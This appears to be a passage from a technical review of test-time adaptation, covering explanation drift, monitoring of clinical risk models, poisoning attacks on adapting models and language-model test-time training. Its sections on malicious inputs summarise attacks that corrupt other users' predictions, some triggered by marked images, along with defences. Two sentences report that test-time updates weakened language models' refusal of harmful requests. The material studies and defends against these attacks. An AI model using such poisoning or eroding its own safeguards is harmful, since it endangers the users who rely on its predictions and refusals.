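A saliency map estimates which features a model relies on, but some maps hardly depend on the model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) compared saliency maps for pictures of clothing from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The Integrated Gradients maps had a structural similarity of 0.69, but the rank correlation between their pixels was −0.003. The maps looked alike, probably because both traced the outline of the garment, but they ranked the pixels in unrelated ways.

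The stability index includes both the rank correlation and the overlap between the top 20% of pixels, so two unrelated networks could score well above zero. A rank correlation of zero contributes 0.5 after rescaling, and random choices of the top 20% of pixels would overlap by about 0.11. An index of 0.9 therefore does not mean that 90% of the model's reasoning has survived. A useful baseline would be the index between two source models that differ only in their random seed, since *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attribution maps can vary between training runs.

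The choice of explanation method also affects how adaptation methods rank. Bahumanya and colleagues ranked them using Integrated Gradients, and this ranking had correlations of 0.56 and 0.59 with those from two versions of Grad-CAM. They regard this as confirmation, but with correlations of this size, many methods could still change places. Some explanation methods would be useless for this purpose. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in a network's upper layers, the maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods barely changed. A hospital could run the same test before choosing a method for monitoring.

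*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews further problems, including evidence that several methods identify important pixels about as well as a random ranking. Looking at the maps cannot replace measuring them. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people judged whether a model was fit for sale, and they recognised defective models mainly by their wrong predictions, even though they could also see the maps.

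### A changed world or a changed model

Explanations can also shift when the model stays the same. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) separated the effects of changing data from those of a changing model, using a detector of fraudulent transactions. The detector is an isolation forest, which flags transactions that can be isolated with only a few random splits of the data. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 60% of the records and applied it unchanged to four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. The distributions of between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had changed, but tests detected no change in how the inputs relate to fraud.

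To check an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five inputs it rated most important with their median values from training and recorded the relative change in the detector's score. For the fixed model, this change fell 9.1%, from 0.0349 in the first period to 0.0317 in the last. The model had not changed, so new transactions must have caused the entire decline. This does not necessarily mean the explanations became less accurate, because importance also spread over more inputs. The top five's share fell from 18% to 17%, so replacing those five should have had a smaller effect anyway.

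Ozechi then kept the transactions the same and changed the model. For detectors retrained on newer data, the old model's explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of the new model's own. The gap was present in the first period and didn't grow. Ozechi interprets it as a fixed loss from using an outdated explanation. It could also come largely from the forest's random splits, and training a second forest on the original records would allow that share to be measured. Retraining from scratch is very different from making thousands of small updates, so these results provide little evidence about carry-over, but the same design could measure it.

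A fixed model's explanations also changed between hospitals in a study of chest X-rays. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly two networks' saliency maps concentrated on the chest. For the convolutional network, concentration fell for five of six findings at an American hospital and for four of ten at two hospitals in Vietnam. At the training hospital, concentration separated correct from wrong positive findings with an AUC of 0.484, no better than chance. In Vietnam the AUC was 0.618, below the 0.685 from the model's confidence. Adding concentration to an error detector tuned at the training hospital made it perform worse in Vietnam.

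Stable explanations also don't guarantee that a model still works as well as before. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added noise to the inputs of fixed models. In one test on synthetic data, the AUC fell from 94.7% to 84.6% while the five most important inputs and their order stayed the same. In another, on criminal-justice records, the false positive rate for a protected group rose from 37.8% to 70.4%. Age was one of the inputs with added noise, but it was not among the five most important before or after.

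### A monitor for a deployed model

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists drift in feature attributions among the properties that teams track, and distinguishes properties of interest from proxies for them. Feature importance is a proxy, so a change in it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that predictions have become worse.

Some methods update their importance estimates while the model learns from a stream of data. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) does this for permutation importance, the increase in a model's error when the values of one input are shuffled. In one test, the researchers swapped two important inputs with two unimportant ones midway, and the estimates reflected the switch immediately. *iSAGE* (2023) tracks another importance score in a similar way and shows that an estimator designed for a fixed model gives wrong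 values when the model or the data change. Both methods need the true outcome of each case. They measure the combined effect of new data and new weights, so they are suited to explaining current predictions but not to detecting drift in the weights.

A fixed reference set separates the two effects. Let $I(W,D)$ be the importance scores of a model with weights $W$ on patients $D$. With source weights $W_0$, current weights $W_t$, reference patients $D_0$ and current patients $D_t$,

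$$I(W_t,D_t)-I(W_0,D_0)=\underbrace{I(W_t,D_0)-I(W_0,D_0)}_{\text{changed model}}+\underbrace{I(W_t,D_t)-I(W_t,D_0)}_{\text{changed patients}}$$

Carry-over can cause only the first difference. The second resembles the signal in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which compares attributions on training data with those on new data. The split can depend on the order of the two changes, so $I(W_0,D_t)$ is worth computing as well.

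The reference set can be a panel of past patients with known outcomes, like the one suggested for the intensive-care comparison, which the software scores again at regular intervals. Each quantity it computes has a blind spot:

| Quantity on the reference set | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ranks | Reliance shifting to other measurements | Whether the shift does harm |
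| AUC | Worse ranking of patients | A shift between equally useful measurements |
| Calibration | Risks that have become too high or too low | A change in how readings relate to risk among current patients |
| Difference from the source model's scores | Any change in the output | Which of the two models is right |

If the model adapts to each patient before predicting, the monitor should also adapt it to each reference patient before measuring feature importance, then discard the update. Otherwise it would measure importance under weights that are never used to make a prediction. This matters most when the hospital resets the weights after every case, because the stored weights never change but the adaptation steps could still shift importance for each patient. AdaTTT's heatmaps show feature importance for one patient across those steps, and measuring it on a reference set would show whether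 the same shift occurs in hundreds of others.

The interval between checks should depend on the number of updates. A unit with 100 patients and hourly updates for each makes 2,400 updates a day, so a weekly check would come after 16,800. ETA's accuracy on the CCC images peaks long before that many updates.

Setting the alarm threshold is harder. Zafar and colleagues compare lists of the top few inputs by how many inputs they share and how many are in the same position. If a new input enters at the top and pushes the others down a place, agreement by position falls to zero even though the others have kept their order. A rank correlation is therefore safer. Their system raised an alert in all 22 of their tests, including one in which the AUC went from 87.00% to 86.99%. Every test contained real drift, so the false alarm rate can't be estimated from them, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge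 the risk of alert fatigue. Testing each of AdaTTT's 292 inputs separately at the 5% level would flag about 15 at every check even if none had changed.

The hospital could reduce such false alarms by adding up the importance of all inputs derived from the same measurement, since a shift in importance from the latest respiratory rate to its 72-hour average means little. It could also resample the reference patients to see how much the ranks vary by chance, and ignore swaps between inputs with nearly equal scores. The reference set should include enough patients from small groups to report their results separately, because the worst group on Waterbirds lost more than ten points of accuracy while the average barely changed.

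A fixed set of patients gradually becomes less typical of the hospital's patients, so the monitor also needs recent patients with known outcomes. For ventilation within 24 hours, those outcomes arrive the next day. They help to interpret an alarm, because if feature importance has shifted and recent results have improved, the model may have made a useful correction for the new hospital. Bahumanya and colleagues accept that some shift can be appropriate and suggest that an alarm could lead to a review, recalibration or a return to the source model.

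## Experiments with malicious inputs

A fixed model normally treats each input separately, so a manipulated image can spoil only the prediction for that image. When a model adapts to its inputs, a manipulated image can also spoil the predictions for other people's unaltered images. Researchers call this *poisoning*.

Malicious inputs can affect other images in the same batch through batch normalisation. If 10 of 200 images have a feature that is 20 units too high, the batch mean rises by one unit, and normalisation shifts that feature down for the other 190 images. Malicious inputs can also affect later cases if the software keeps the updated weights. Resetting the weights prevents this but does not protect the other images in the same batch.

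### Harm within a batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues studied the first route in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023). They assumed a powerful attacker who knows the model's current weights, can see the other images in the batch, and can submit any valid image, even one that looks odd. In each trial, the attacker tried to make the model give one benign image a particular wrong label. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded.

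| Harmful images in a batch of 200 | CIFAR-10-C, new batch statistics only | CIFAR-10-C, Tent | ImageNet-C, new batch statistics only | ImageNet-C, Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | 80.8 | 75.7 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 23.2 | 99.5 | 98.7 |
| 20 | 55.5 | 45.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 92.8 | 83.9 | – | – |

The method that only recomputes batch statistics changes no learned weights, yet it was at least as vulnerable as Tent, so restoring the weights between batches would have made little difference. The attacker could also target all the benign images in a batch at once. With 20 malicious images in each batch, Tent's error rate on the benign ImageNet-C images rose from 45.5% to 75.0%.

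Wu and colleagues reduced the danger by mixing the batch statistics with those from training, which an attacker cannot change. They gave the training statistics 60% of the weight and used a source network trained to resist manipulated images. The attack's success rate with 20 harmful images then fell to about 20%, with little loss of accuracy on benign images. They warn that an attack with more harmful images could still succeed.

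*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attacker who knows the model's original weights but not the adapted weights, the adaptation method or anyone else's images. The attacker tries to make the model mislabel only images that carry a certain mark and behave normally on the rest. When the attacker supplied half of each batch, the attack succeeded on 90% to 96% of CIFAR-10-C images with one kind of mark, compared with about 3% without an attack. The success rate averaged about 60% when the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when the share was usually close to 10%.

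The predicted classes stayed in nearly their usual proportions throughout. Alarms that detect when predictions concentrate on a few classes, like the one Lim and colleagues use to trigger resets, would probably miss such an attack.

### Harm through kept weights

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) tested how an attacker's inputs affect people who use the model afterward. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or outputs, but knows which adaptation method it uses and has images similar to its training data. The researchers fed malicious images to the model, then measured its accuracy on 1,000 other images.

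Cong and colleagues attacked four methods, including the online version of test-time training on rotations, which keeps its updates. Its accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images fell from about 64% to 31% after 50 harmful images and to 27% after 100. They did not test the version that resets its weights, in which the harmful images could not have affected later ones.

The attack did less damage when benign images were mixed in with the harmful ones. When about half of 100 incoming images were harmful, accuracy on clean images was 88.5%, compared with 93.4% without an attack. But a long period of benign use beforehand gave little protection. Training on 5,000 blurred images raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and 100 harmful images then lowered it by 22.6 points.

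Ordinary images helped much more when they came after the harmful ones. DUA, another of the methods attacked, updates only its running averages of the batch-normalisation statistics. Its accuracy on blurred images was 66.2% after 500 harmful images followed by 500 ordinary ones, and 44.4% when the order was reversed. It recovered because, under DUA's settings, each new image by that stage contributes about 0.5% of the average, so 500 ordinary images reduce the weight of everything earlier to about 8%. Cong and colleagues saw broadly similar recoveries with the other methods. Carrying updates over from one image to the next can therefore undo the damage it causes, but users get predictions from the damaged model until the recovery is complete.

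DUA could also fail without a carefully designed attack. Ten images with plain random noise lowered its accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%. The paper's introduction attributes this drop to test-time training, but the detailed results show that it was DUA's. DUA gives the earliest images the most weight, and the first ten supply just over half of its running averages.

### A more realistic attacker

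Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier studies may have exaggerated the danger. An outside attacker would rarely see a model's current weights or other people's images, and could hardly submit all the harmful images before anyone else used the service. The researchers repeated the attacks without these three advantages.

Their rules still give the attacker a lot of power. The attacker supplies half of all images and may change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. The malicious images arrive in separate batches, between those of honest users, so they can affect honest users' results only through what the model retains from earlier batches. The table shows error rates, in percent, on honest users' CIFAR-10-C images.

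| Method | No attack | Attack of Wu and colleagues, adapted to the new rules | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 19.1 |

The older attack became much less effective, and even the strongest attack barely affected CoTTA and ROID. On ImageNet-C, all four methods that Su and colleagues tested still made fewer errors under attack than the source model. Tent had the highest error rate of the four, 78.0%, compared with 82.1% for the source model. A hospital that gave up adaptation only because of such attacks could therefore end up with a less accurate model. But these error rates are averages over all benign images, so an attack on one particular person would barely change them.

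Su and colleagues also added defences to plain entropy minimisation. One of their attacks uses images that the model classifies confidently but wrongly, and the other uses images that it classifies with low confidence.

| Defence | Error with confident harmful images | Error with uncertain harmful images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Skip uncertain images | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| Also train for the same prediction on altered copies | 24.0 | 20.1 |
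| Also average the weights over time | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| Random restoration of 1% of the weights per step, alone | 29.7 | 50.7 |

Of the methods compared, random restoration is the closest to a reset. It helped, but each weight goes 100 steps on average before it returns to its source value, and new harmful batches keep arriving during that time. A full reset after every batch would have blocked this route of attack completely, because the harmful and honest images were in separate batches.

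### What a reset removes, and what it leaves

None of these studies tested a per-instance reset as a defence, but its main effects follow from how it works.

| Harmful input affects | One case at a time, with resets | Batches, with a reset after each | Batches, with kept updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Others in the same batch | No shared batch | Yes | Yes |
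| Later cases | No | No | Yes |

Methods that adapt to single samples make independent predictions only if the weights are reset after each sample. Wu and colleagues left these methods out on the grounds that each prediction is independent. But the online version of test-time training also adapts to one image at a time, without resetting the weights, and Cong and colleagues badly degraded its performance with malicious inputs.

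The reset also has to cover everything the software retains. DUA's running averages, VPTTA's stored prompts and GAIN's class statistics could all let a malicious input affect later cases, even if the learned weights don't change after training.

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that updates kept within a single conversation weakened the safety training of four language models. Resetting the weights at the end of the conversation protects the next user but does not prevent this weakening during the conversation.

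Filtering inputs could protect both the current batch and later cases, but only if the filter recognises the harmful ones. Skipping uncertain images helped much less against the confident attack in the table above. It also failed against Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, whose images had lower entropy than benign ones. Cong and colleagues instead tried to clean images by compressing them, reducing their colour depth or randomly resizing them, but none of these methods worked. Including harmful examples in the original training prevented the damage, but it lowered accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long.

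*MedBN* (2024) makes the batch statistics harder to move by using the median, which a few extreme values barely affect. When Tent used this defence, Nguyen and Nguyen's attack still succeeded on 78% of images with one kind of mark, down from 90%. The test was severe because the attacker supplied half of the batch, the point at which a median stops giving any guarantee.

Defences can also fail when the attack changes. Averaging the weights over time cut the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%, but a simple change to the harmful images raised it again to about 41%. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that many supposedly robust methods target noisy or correlated streams rather than deliberate attacks, and proposes an additional defence that can wrap around these methods. Resetting the weights has an advantage here because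 it requires no assumptions about what the harmful inputs look like.

Updating fewer weights is a less dependable safeguard. Cong and colleagues found that test-time training was the easiest to attack of the four methods they tested, and they think this is because it updates the whole encoder. Tent, which changes only normalisation settings, lost 12.5 points on foggy images after 40 harmful batches of 200 images. But the methods also differ in their loss functions and batch sizes. DUA, which adjusts under 1% of a network's parameters, still lost 34 points after ten noisy images. Normalisation settings are few, but they rescale the features of every input, so a small change can have a large effect.

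### Faulty sensors and data feeds

These experiments describe a service that lets strangers upload images. An intensive-care model takes its inputs from bedside monitors and laboratory systems, and someone able to falsify those could do more direct harm by changing a result that doctors read. It would also be hard to supply half of the inputs, or even 5%, unnoticed in a unit where every record belongs to a patient in a bed. The threat becomes more plausible if several hospitals share one adapting model, because a security failure at one hospital could then affect patients at all the others.

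Faulty equipment seems a more likely source of harmful inputs than an attacker. A loose sensor may report a dangerously low oxygen saturation in a healthy patient. If a laboratory feed switches blood glucose from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, the values for all patients drop by a factor of 18 at the same time.

Attackers choose inputs to do the most damage, so accidental faults of the same size should usually do less. When Cong and colleagues adapted models to one type of image corruption and tested them on another, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, whereas their harmful images consistently lowered it. However, DUA failed on random noise, which shows that some methods are fragile even without an attacker.

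The earlier two-measurement example shows how much a single bad reading could do. There, the size of an update grows with the square of the reading. Suppose a patient's blood urea is average, but a fault records the respiratory rate as ten standard deviations above the mean. One step with $\eta=0.05$ then changes the weights from (0.8, 0.6) to

$$(0.8,\;0.6)+0.05\times(-2)\times(10,\;0)=(-0.2,\;0.6)$$

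The model now treats fast breathing as a sign of low risk. The patient's own score drops from 8 to −2, and resetting the weights afterwards does not change that score. If the weights carry over, the model scores the next patients with the reversed weight, which takes about six ordinary patients on average to become positive again. The weights then keep moving towards (0.6, 0.8) and do not return to their values in the source model.

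A range check would prevent most of this. If the software capped readings at three standard deviations, the same fault would lower the weight of respiratory rate only from 0.8 to 0.71. Capping the size of each update would help similarly, and neither measure requires anyone to recognise an attack. But they would do little about a wrong unit if the converted values still fell within the normal range.

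Adaptation might even compensate for readings in the wrong unit while the fault lasts. But once technicians correct the feed, any updates the model has kept would suit data that no longer arrive. A model that resets after every case discards those updates before the next input, but the patient's record may still contain the faulty values. Because AdaTTT's inputs include 72-hour averages, a faulty value can keep affecting that patient's scores for days unless someone also corrects the stored readings.

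## Experiments with language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Any text therefore supplies its own training targets, so a model can train on a user's document without labels. Most methods that do this discard the updates after one task, one query or one text. Fewer tests keep updates over a long sequence, and most of those appeared in 2025 and 2026.

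### An adapter for each task

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, left the model's own weights frozen and trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapter consists of two thin matrices whose product the software adds:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 0.8% as many entries as $W_0$. Removing the adapter restores the source model exactly, so a reset takes almost no computation.

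The researchers used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, and the task is to produce the output for a new input grid. The software hides the output of one example pair and trains the adapter to predict it from the others, repeating this for different pairs and for rotated, flipped and recoloured copies. Unlike the self-supervised tasks used on images and patient records, this training uses labels, but only those given in the puzzle's examples.

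With a separate adapter for each of 80 puzzles, the model solved seven more than with a single adapter trained on all of them. Akyürek and colleagues equate seven puzzles with 24%, which implies that the separate adapters solved 29 and the shared adapter 22. The difference is significant at the 5% level only if the shared adapter solved at most one puzzle that the separate adapters missed.

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, gave the opposite result. With ten examples per task, accuracy was 50.5% when the examples were put in the prompt and 57.8% with a separate adapter for each task. A shared adapter did better still.

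Akyürek and colleagues attribute the reversal to how easily the model can tell the tasks apart. All ARC puzzles have the same format but different rules, so their gradients may conflict. In BIG-Bench Hard, written instructions identify each task, and training on some tasks improves results on others. For example, training on logic problems with five objects also helps with problems that have three. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used models of different sizes, and only the ARC model had been trained on synthetic puzzles beforehand.

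The two comparisons show when mixing tasks helps or hurts, but they don't measure drift as updates accumulate. The shared adapter trains on examples from every task before it answers any of them, whereas a deployed model would not have seen the later tasks yet. Patient records share a common format, as ARC puzzles do, but a hospital model answers the same question about every patient, so its updates should conflict less.

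### Training on similar texts

In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) adapted models without example answers. For each test text, they retrieved up to 50 similar texts from the Pile, a 1.3-terabyte collection, and trained the model on them, taking one gradient step for each retrieved text, or several if it was long. They then restored the pretrained weights before the next test text.

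Hardt and Sun measured performance in bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on 50 neighbours reduced it by about 20% for a small GPT-2 model, and most of that reduction came from the first 20. The reduction exceeded 60% on computer code, which was not part of GPT-2's training data, but was smaller on web text similar to that data. The software searched with the same text that it later scored, so Hardt and Sun also tried searching with the first half and scoring only the second, which barely changed the results.

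They did not test what happens if updates accumulate. They expected accumulation to make sense only if each text resembled the one before, a condition that also mattered when Wang, Sun and colleagues shuffled their video frames. Even within a single test text, training on the same neighbours from most to least similar worked significantly better than training in the reverse order.

### Layers that learn while reading

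A standard transformer compares each new token with all earlier ones, which becomes slow in long texts. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced this comparison with a layer whose memory is itself a small model $f$ with weights $W$. For each token's features $x_t$, the layer takes a gradient step on a reconstruction loss and then computes its output:

$$\ell(W;x_t)=\lVert f(\theta_Kx_t;W)-\theta_Vx_t\rVert^2$$

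$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\nabla\ell(W_{t-1};x_t),\qquad z_t=f(\theta_Qx_t;W_t)$$

The matrices $\theta_K$, $\theta_V$ and $\theta_Q$ stay fixed while the model reads. Ordinary training sets them beforehand so that the inner updates help predict the next token, much as in Chen, Gui and Luo's network for brain and heart recordings.

The inner weights accumulate changes throughout each text and are reset before the next. The model's predictions kept improving as it read further into texts of up to 32,000 tokens, while those of Mamba, a network with a simpler fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000. The software computed gradients for 16 tokens at a time, so it updated the weights about 2,000 times over a 32,000-token text.

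Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped the separate reconstruction task and trained directly on predicting the next token. Their model updates some of the layers in the last quarter of the network after every 1,000 tokens or so. Before deployment, training chooses starting weights $W_0$ that will work well after such updates. With one update per token, the loss it minimises is

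$$\mathcal L(W_0)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Ordinary pretraining would instead use $\ell_t(W_0)$, as if the weights would stay fixed at test time. In a small test network, updates helped only slightly without this preparation, but with it they brought performance close to that of a standard transformer.

On texts of 128,000 tokens, the full method with three billion parameters predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer and was 2.7 times as fast. But it was poor at recalling details. When the researchers hid a pass key in a text of that length, the model retrieved it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard transformer. A network with the same limited attention window and no updates retrieved it 7% of the time, so the updates had not stored the key in a usable form.

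The model must also revise what it has stored. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) points out that if someone moves a key from the pantry to the bedroom, remembering it as being in the pantry is as wrong as forgetting it. Next-token prediction trains this ability only indirectly, because predicting the rest of a text may never require knowing where the key is.

Resetting the weights before each new text is equivalent to resetting them between patients, which the patient studies did not test. It can work when training prepares the network for it. Tandon and colleagues also added a frozen layer beside each updated one to protect what the model had learned in pretraining. A hospital that adds test-time updates to a finished model would have neither that preparation nor the frozen layers.

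### Seven tasks or eleven

In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when updates carry over from one text task to another. They trained a network to find answers in English passages, then gave it questions with typing, speech-recognition or translation errors, questions in other languages, and passages from other sources. The short streams had seven tasks, and the long ones added four more. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over three task orders.

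| Method | Seven tasks | Eleven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 52.5 | 55.9 |
| Tent | 32.3 | 21.3 |
| CoTTA | 49.1 | 29.1 |
| SAR | 52.2 | 52.1 |
| CTTA-T | 54.0 | 57.7 |

CoTTA was 3.5 points below the source model on the short streams and 26.8 below on the long ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate in all the older methods until the methods collapse. That conclusion is too strong for SAR, which lost only 3.9 points on the long streams. CoTTA also did not decline when Liu and colleagues started from a network trained to be more robust. It was then 4.7 points below the source model on the short streams and 4.4 below on the long ones.

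The extra tasks make it hard to isolate the effect of length, and task order also had a large effect. On the same eleven tasks, Tent scored 36.0% in one order and 8.3% in another. With the more robust network, Tent scored highest in the second order, at 55.9%, so whether an order is safe may depend on the model.

CTTA-T uses an averaged teacher and randomly restores some of the teacher's weights to their source values. Restoring them added 5.5 points on the short streams and 11.0 on the long ones. Without this step, the method scored below the source model on both. Pulling the weights back towards their source values was therefore essential here, as it was for several image methods. Liu and colleagues did not test a full reset between tasks.

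### Writing facts into the weights

Some researchers want updates to last, so that a model can learn new facts after its release. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write out the implications of a passage and then train on them. When the model answered questions about the passage without seeing the text, this training raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 47.0%. As the model did this with one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse completely. *STABLE* (2025) limits forgetting by checking each update before it is applied, and can reject the update or change its size.

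O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured this forgetting more closely. They taught a model 20 invented facts in sequence, such as that a certain metal melts when it gets colder. For each fact, they trained a new adapter and merged it into the weights before moving to the next. The final model answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when the training data repeated one statement of each fact, and 46% when the data included 24 varied examples, such as rewordings and consequences.

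A second experiment varied the training data for one fact and for the ten that followed it:

| Training data for the first fact | Accuracy after ten repetitive updates | Accuracy after ten varied updates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The later updates almost entirely determined whether the model retained the first fact. The reason is less certain, because repeating a statement also changes the weights more than training on varied examples does.

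In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. In the median case, though, the statement of that fact kept 69% of its increase in probability from training. About two thirds of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. Recent updates had apparently changed the model's answers without erasing the older information.

For a risk predictor, forgetting earlier patients matters less than losing abilities from the original training. O'Neill and colleagues also saw worse results on general tests of knowledge and arithmetic, which is closer to the drift that matters in a hospital. But their updates were meant to teach facts that contradicted what the model had learned in training, so they may have done more damage than small self-supervised updates would.

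Limiting how far the weights can move does not necessarily prevent forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes updates that leave the released model file unchanged, bit for bit, but after three further updates the model retained only 31% of its recall on the first task.

Updates can also weaken safety training. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found that even brief updates that are then discarded can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, though the largest models were more resistant to some of these updates.

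### Remembering a user without changing the weights

An assistant can recall a user's preferences without any training. The software stores notes or old conversations as text and adds the relevant parts to the prompt. O'Neill and colleagues used a version of this as a control. With the fact in the prompt, the original model answered 91% of questions acceptably, compared with 4% without it, and its weights stayed the same. (They graded these answers more leniently than those behind the 46%.)

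In their survey, Niu and colleagues count both external memory and adapters as part of a system's state. If a company saves conversations only to train a later model, they treat that as a separate process. For drift, the important question is which weights change and for whom.

| What the system keeps | Whose weights change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes or chat history | Nobody's | Delete the text |
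| An adapter for each user | That user's | Remove the adapter |
| Updates merged into a shared model | Everyone's | Restore a saved copy of the weights |
| Conversations for later training | Everyone's, once a new version is released | Return to the previous version |

Separate adapters would prevent one user's updates from affecting another's answers, although errors could still accumulate within each adapter. A product that "learns" or "remembers" could fit any row of the table, so its behaviour alone does not show that it updates weights for each user, and confirming that would take a technical description from its maker. Stored notes can also contain mistakes that affect later answers, but a person can read and correct a note much more easily than a change spread across millions of weights.

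## Models updated in hospital use, and the rules on updating them

Hospitals usually update a predictive model by retraining it on past patients with known outcomes, then using the new version for everyone. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), a study of risk models for surgical patients, describes this focus on one common model as current practice. Test-time training would instead give each patient a slightly different model.

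Hospitals have published little about even ordinary updating. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) mentions only a few recent reports on monitoring systems in operation. Pearce, Nemati and colleagues (2025), in *Can we predict the future of respiratory failure prediction?*, write that hospitals outside a handful of academic institutions rarely build such models into their daily work, partly because the models are hard to maintain as patients and practices change. Two published examples of models in live use are Vent.io in San Diego and Control Tower at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Neither trains on the patient whose risk it predicts.

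### A minimum AUC for Vent.io

From January 2024, Lam and colleagues ran Vent.io, the ventilation model that AdaTTT builds on, in "silent mode", scoring live patients without alerting staff. Their plan for updates sets a minimum AUC of 0.85. The software compares predictions with outcomes over the past month, and an AUC below the minimum triggers fine-tuning on the previous four months of records. At a new hospital, the researchers first test the model on at least five months of past records. If it fails, they train it on 80% of those records and test it on the other 20%, and the hospital can use it only if it passes this second test.

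The live San Diego model passed its checks in the first month, so it needed no update. The plan led to retraining only in a simulated move to the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data.

A month is also a short time to judge a model when only 16 patients go on a ventilator. If each stay counts as one case, the Hanley–McNeil formula implies that a model with a true AUC of 0.90 would fall below 0.85 by chance in about one month in six, and a model with a true AUC of 0.80 would score at least 0.85 in nearly one month in four. A longer window would reduce both kinds of error, but the hospital would take longer to notice a real decline.

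Outcomes can also become misleading once staff respond to alerts. If early treatment keeps a patient off the ventilator, a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records, and retraining could teach the model to ignore the signs that prompted the treatment. Silent mode and self-supervised updates both avoid this problem.

### Control Tower and the missing blood tests

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the Mayo Clinic monitors Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care, which relieves the symptoms and stress of serious illness. The clinic introduced the model in 2018 and was still using it in July 2023. It has 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. Four team members take month-long turns checking it every Monday and Thursday,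 and each check takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong.

The team had planned to collect outcomes for these checks, but other work took priority. The checks therefore compare inputs and predicted probabilities from the past two weeks with those from training. They can't show whether patients with the same readings now face a different risk.

Even small trends in predictions can be hard to judge without outcome data. Faust and colleagues report that the average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which they consider functionally small. If they mean percentage points, it would rise by about 3.7 points over two years, which is a lot for a model whose predictions cluster near zero.

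Most of the 14 problems in their published sample came from databases, servers and software upgrades. One was a gradual fall in the number of recorded tests for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. The laboratory had adopted a new code for the test that did not appear in the training data. The team linked the new code to the old input, which solved the problem without retraining. Their policy is to look for faults like this before considering retraining.

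If a model updates itself on every patient, the hospital has no time for such an investigation, because the model would start adapting to the missing tests immediately. If the adaptation kept the predictions looking normal, a monitor that checked only the predictions could miss the fault, so the hospital would have to monitor the raw inputs as well.

### How quickly a fixed model ages

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated five years of use at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. Their model predicts from the first assessment on arrival whether a child will need admission. The data covered 409,307 visits. The sum of a day's predicted probabilities is the expected number of admissions, and the bed error is the difference between that and the actual number. The hospital admitted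 about 38 children a day.

| Retraining | AUC | Average bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Every two weeks | 0.843 | 2.61 |
| Every month | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Every year | 0.837 | 4.08 |
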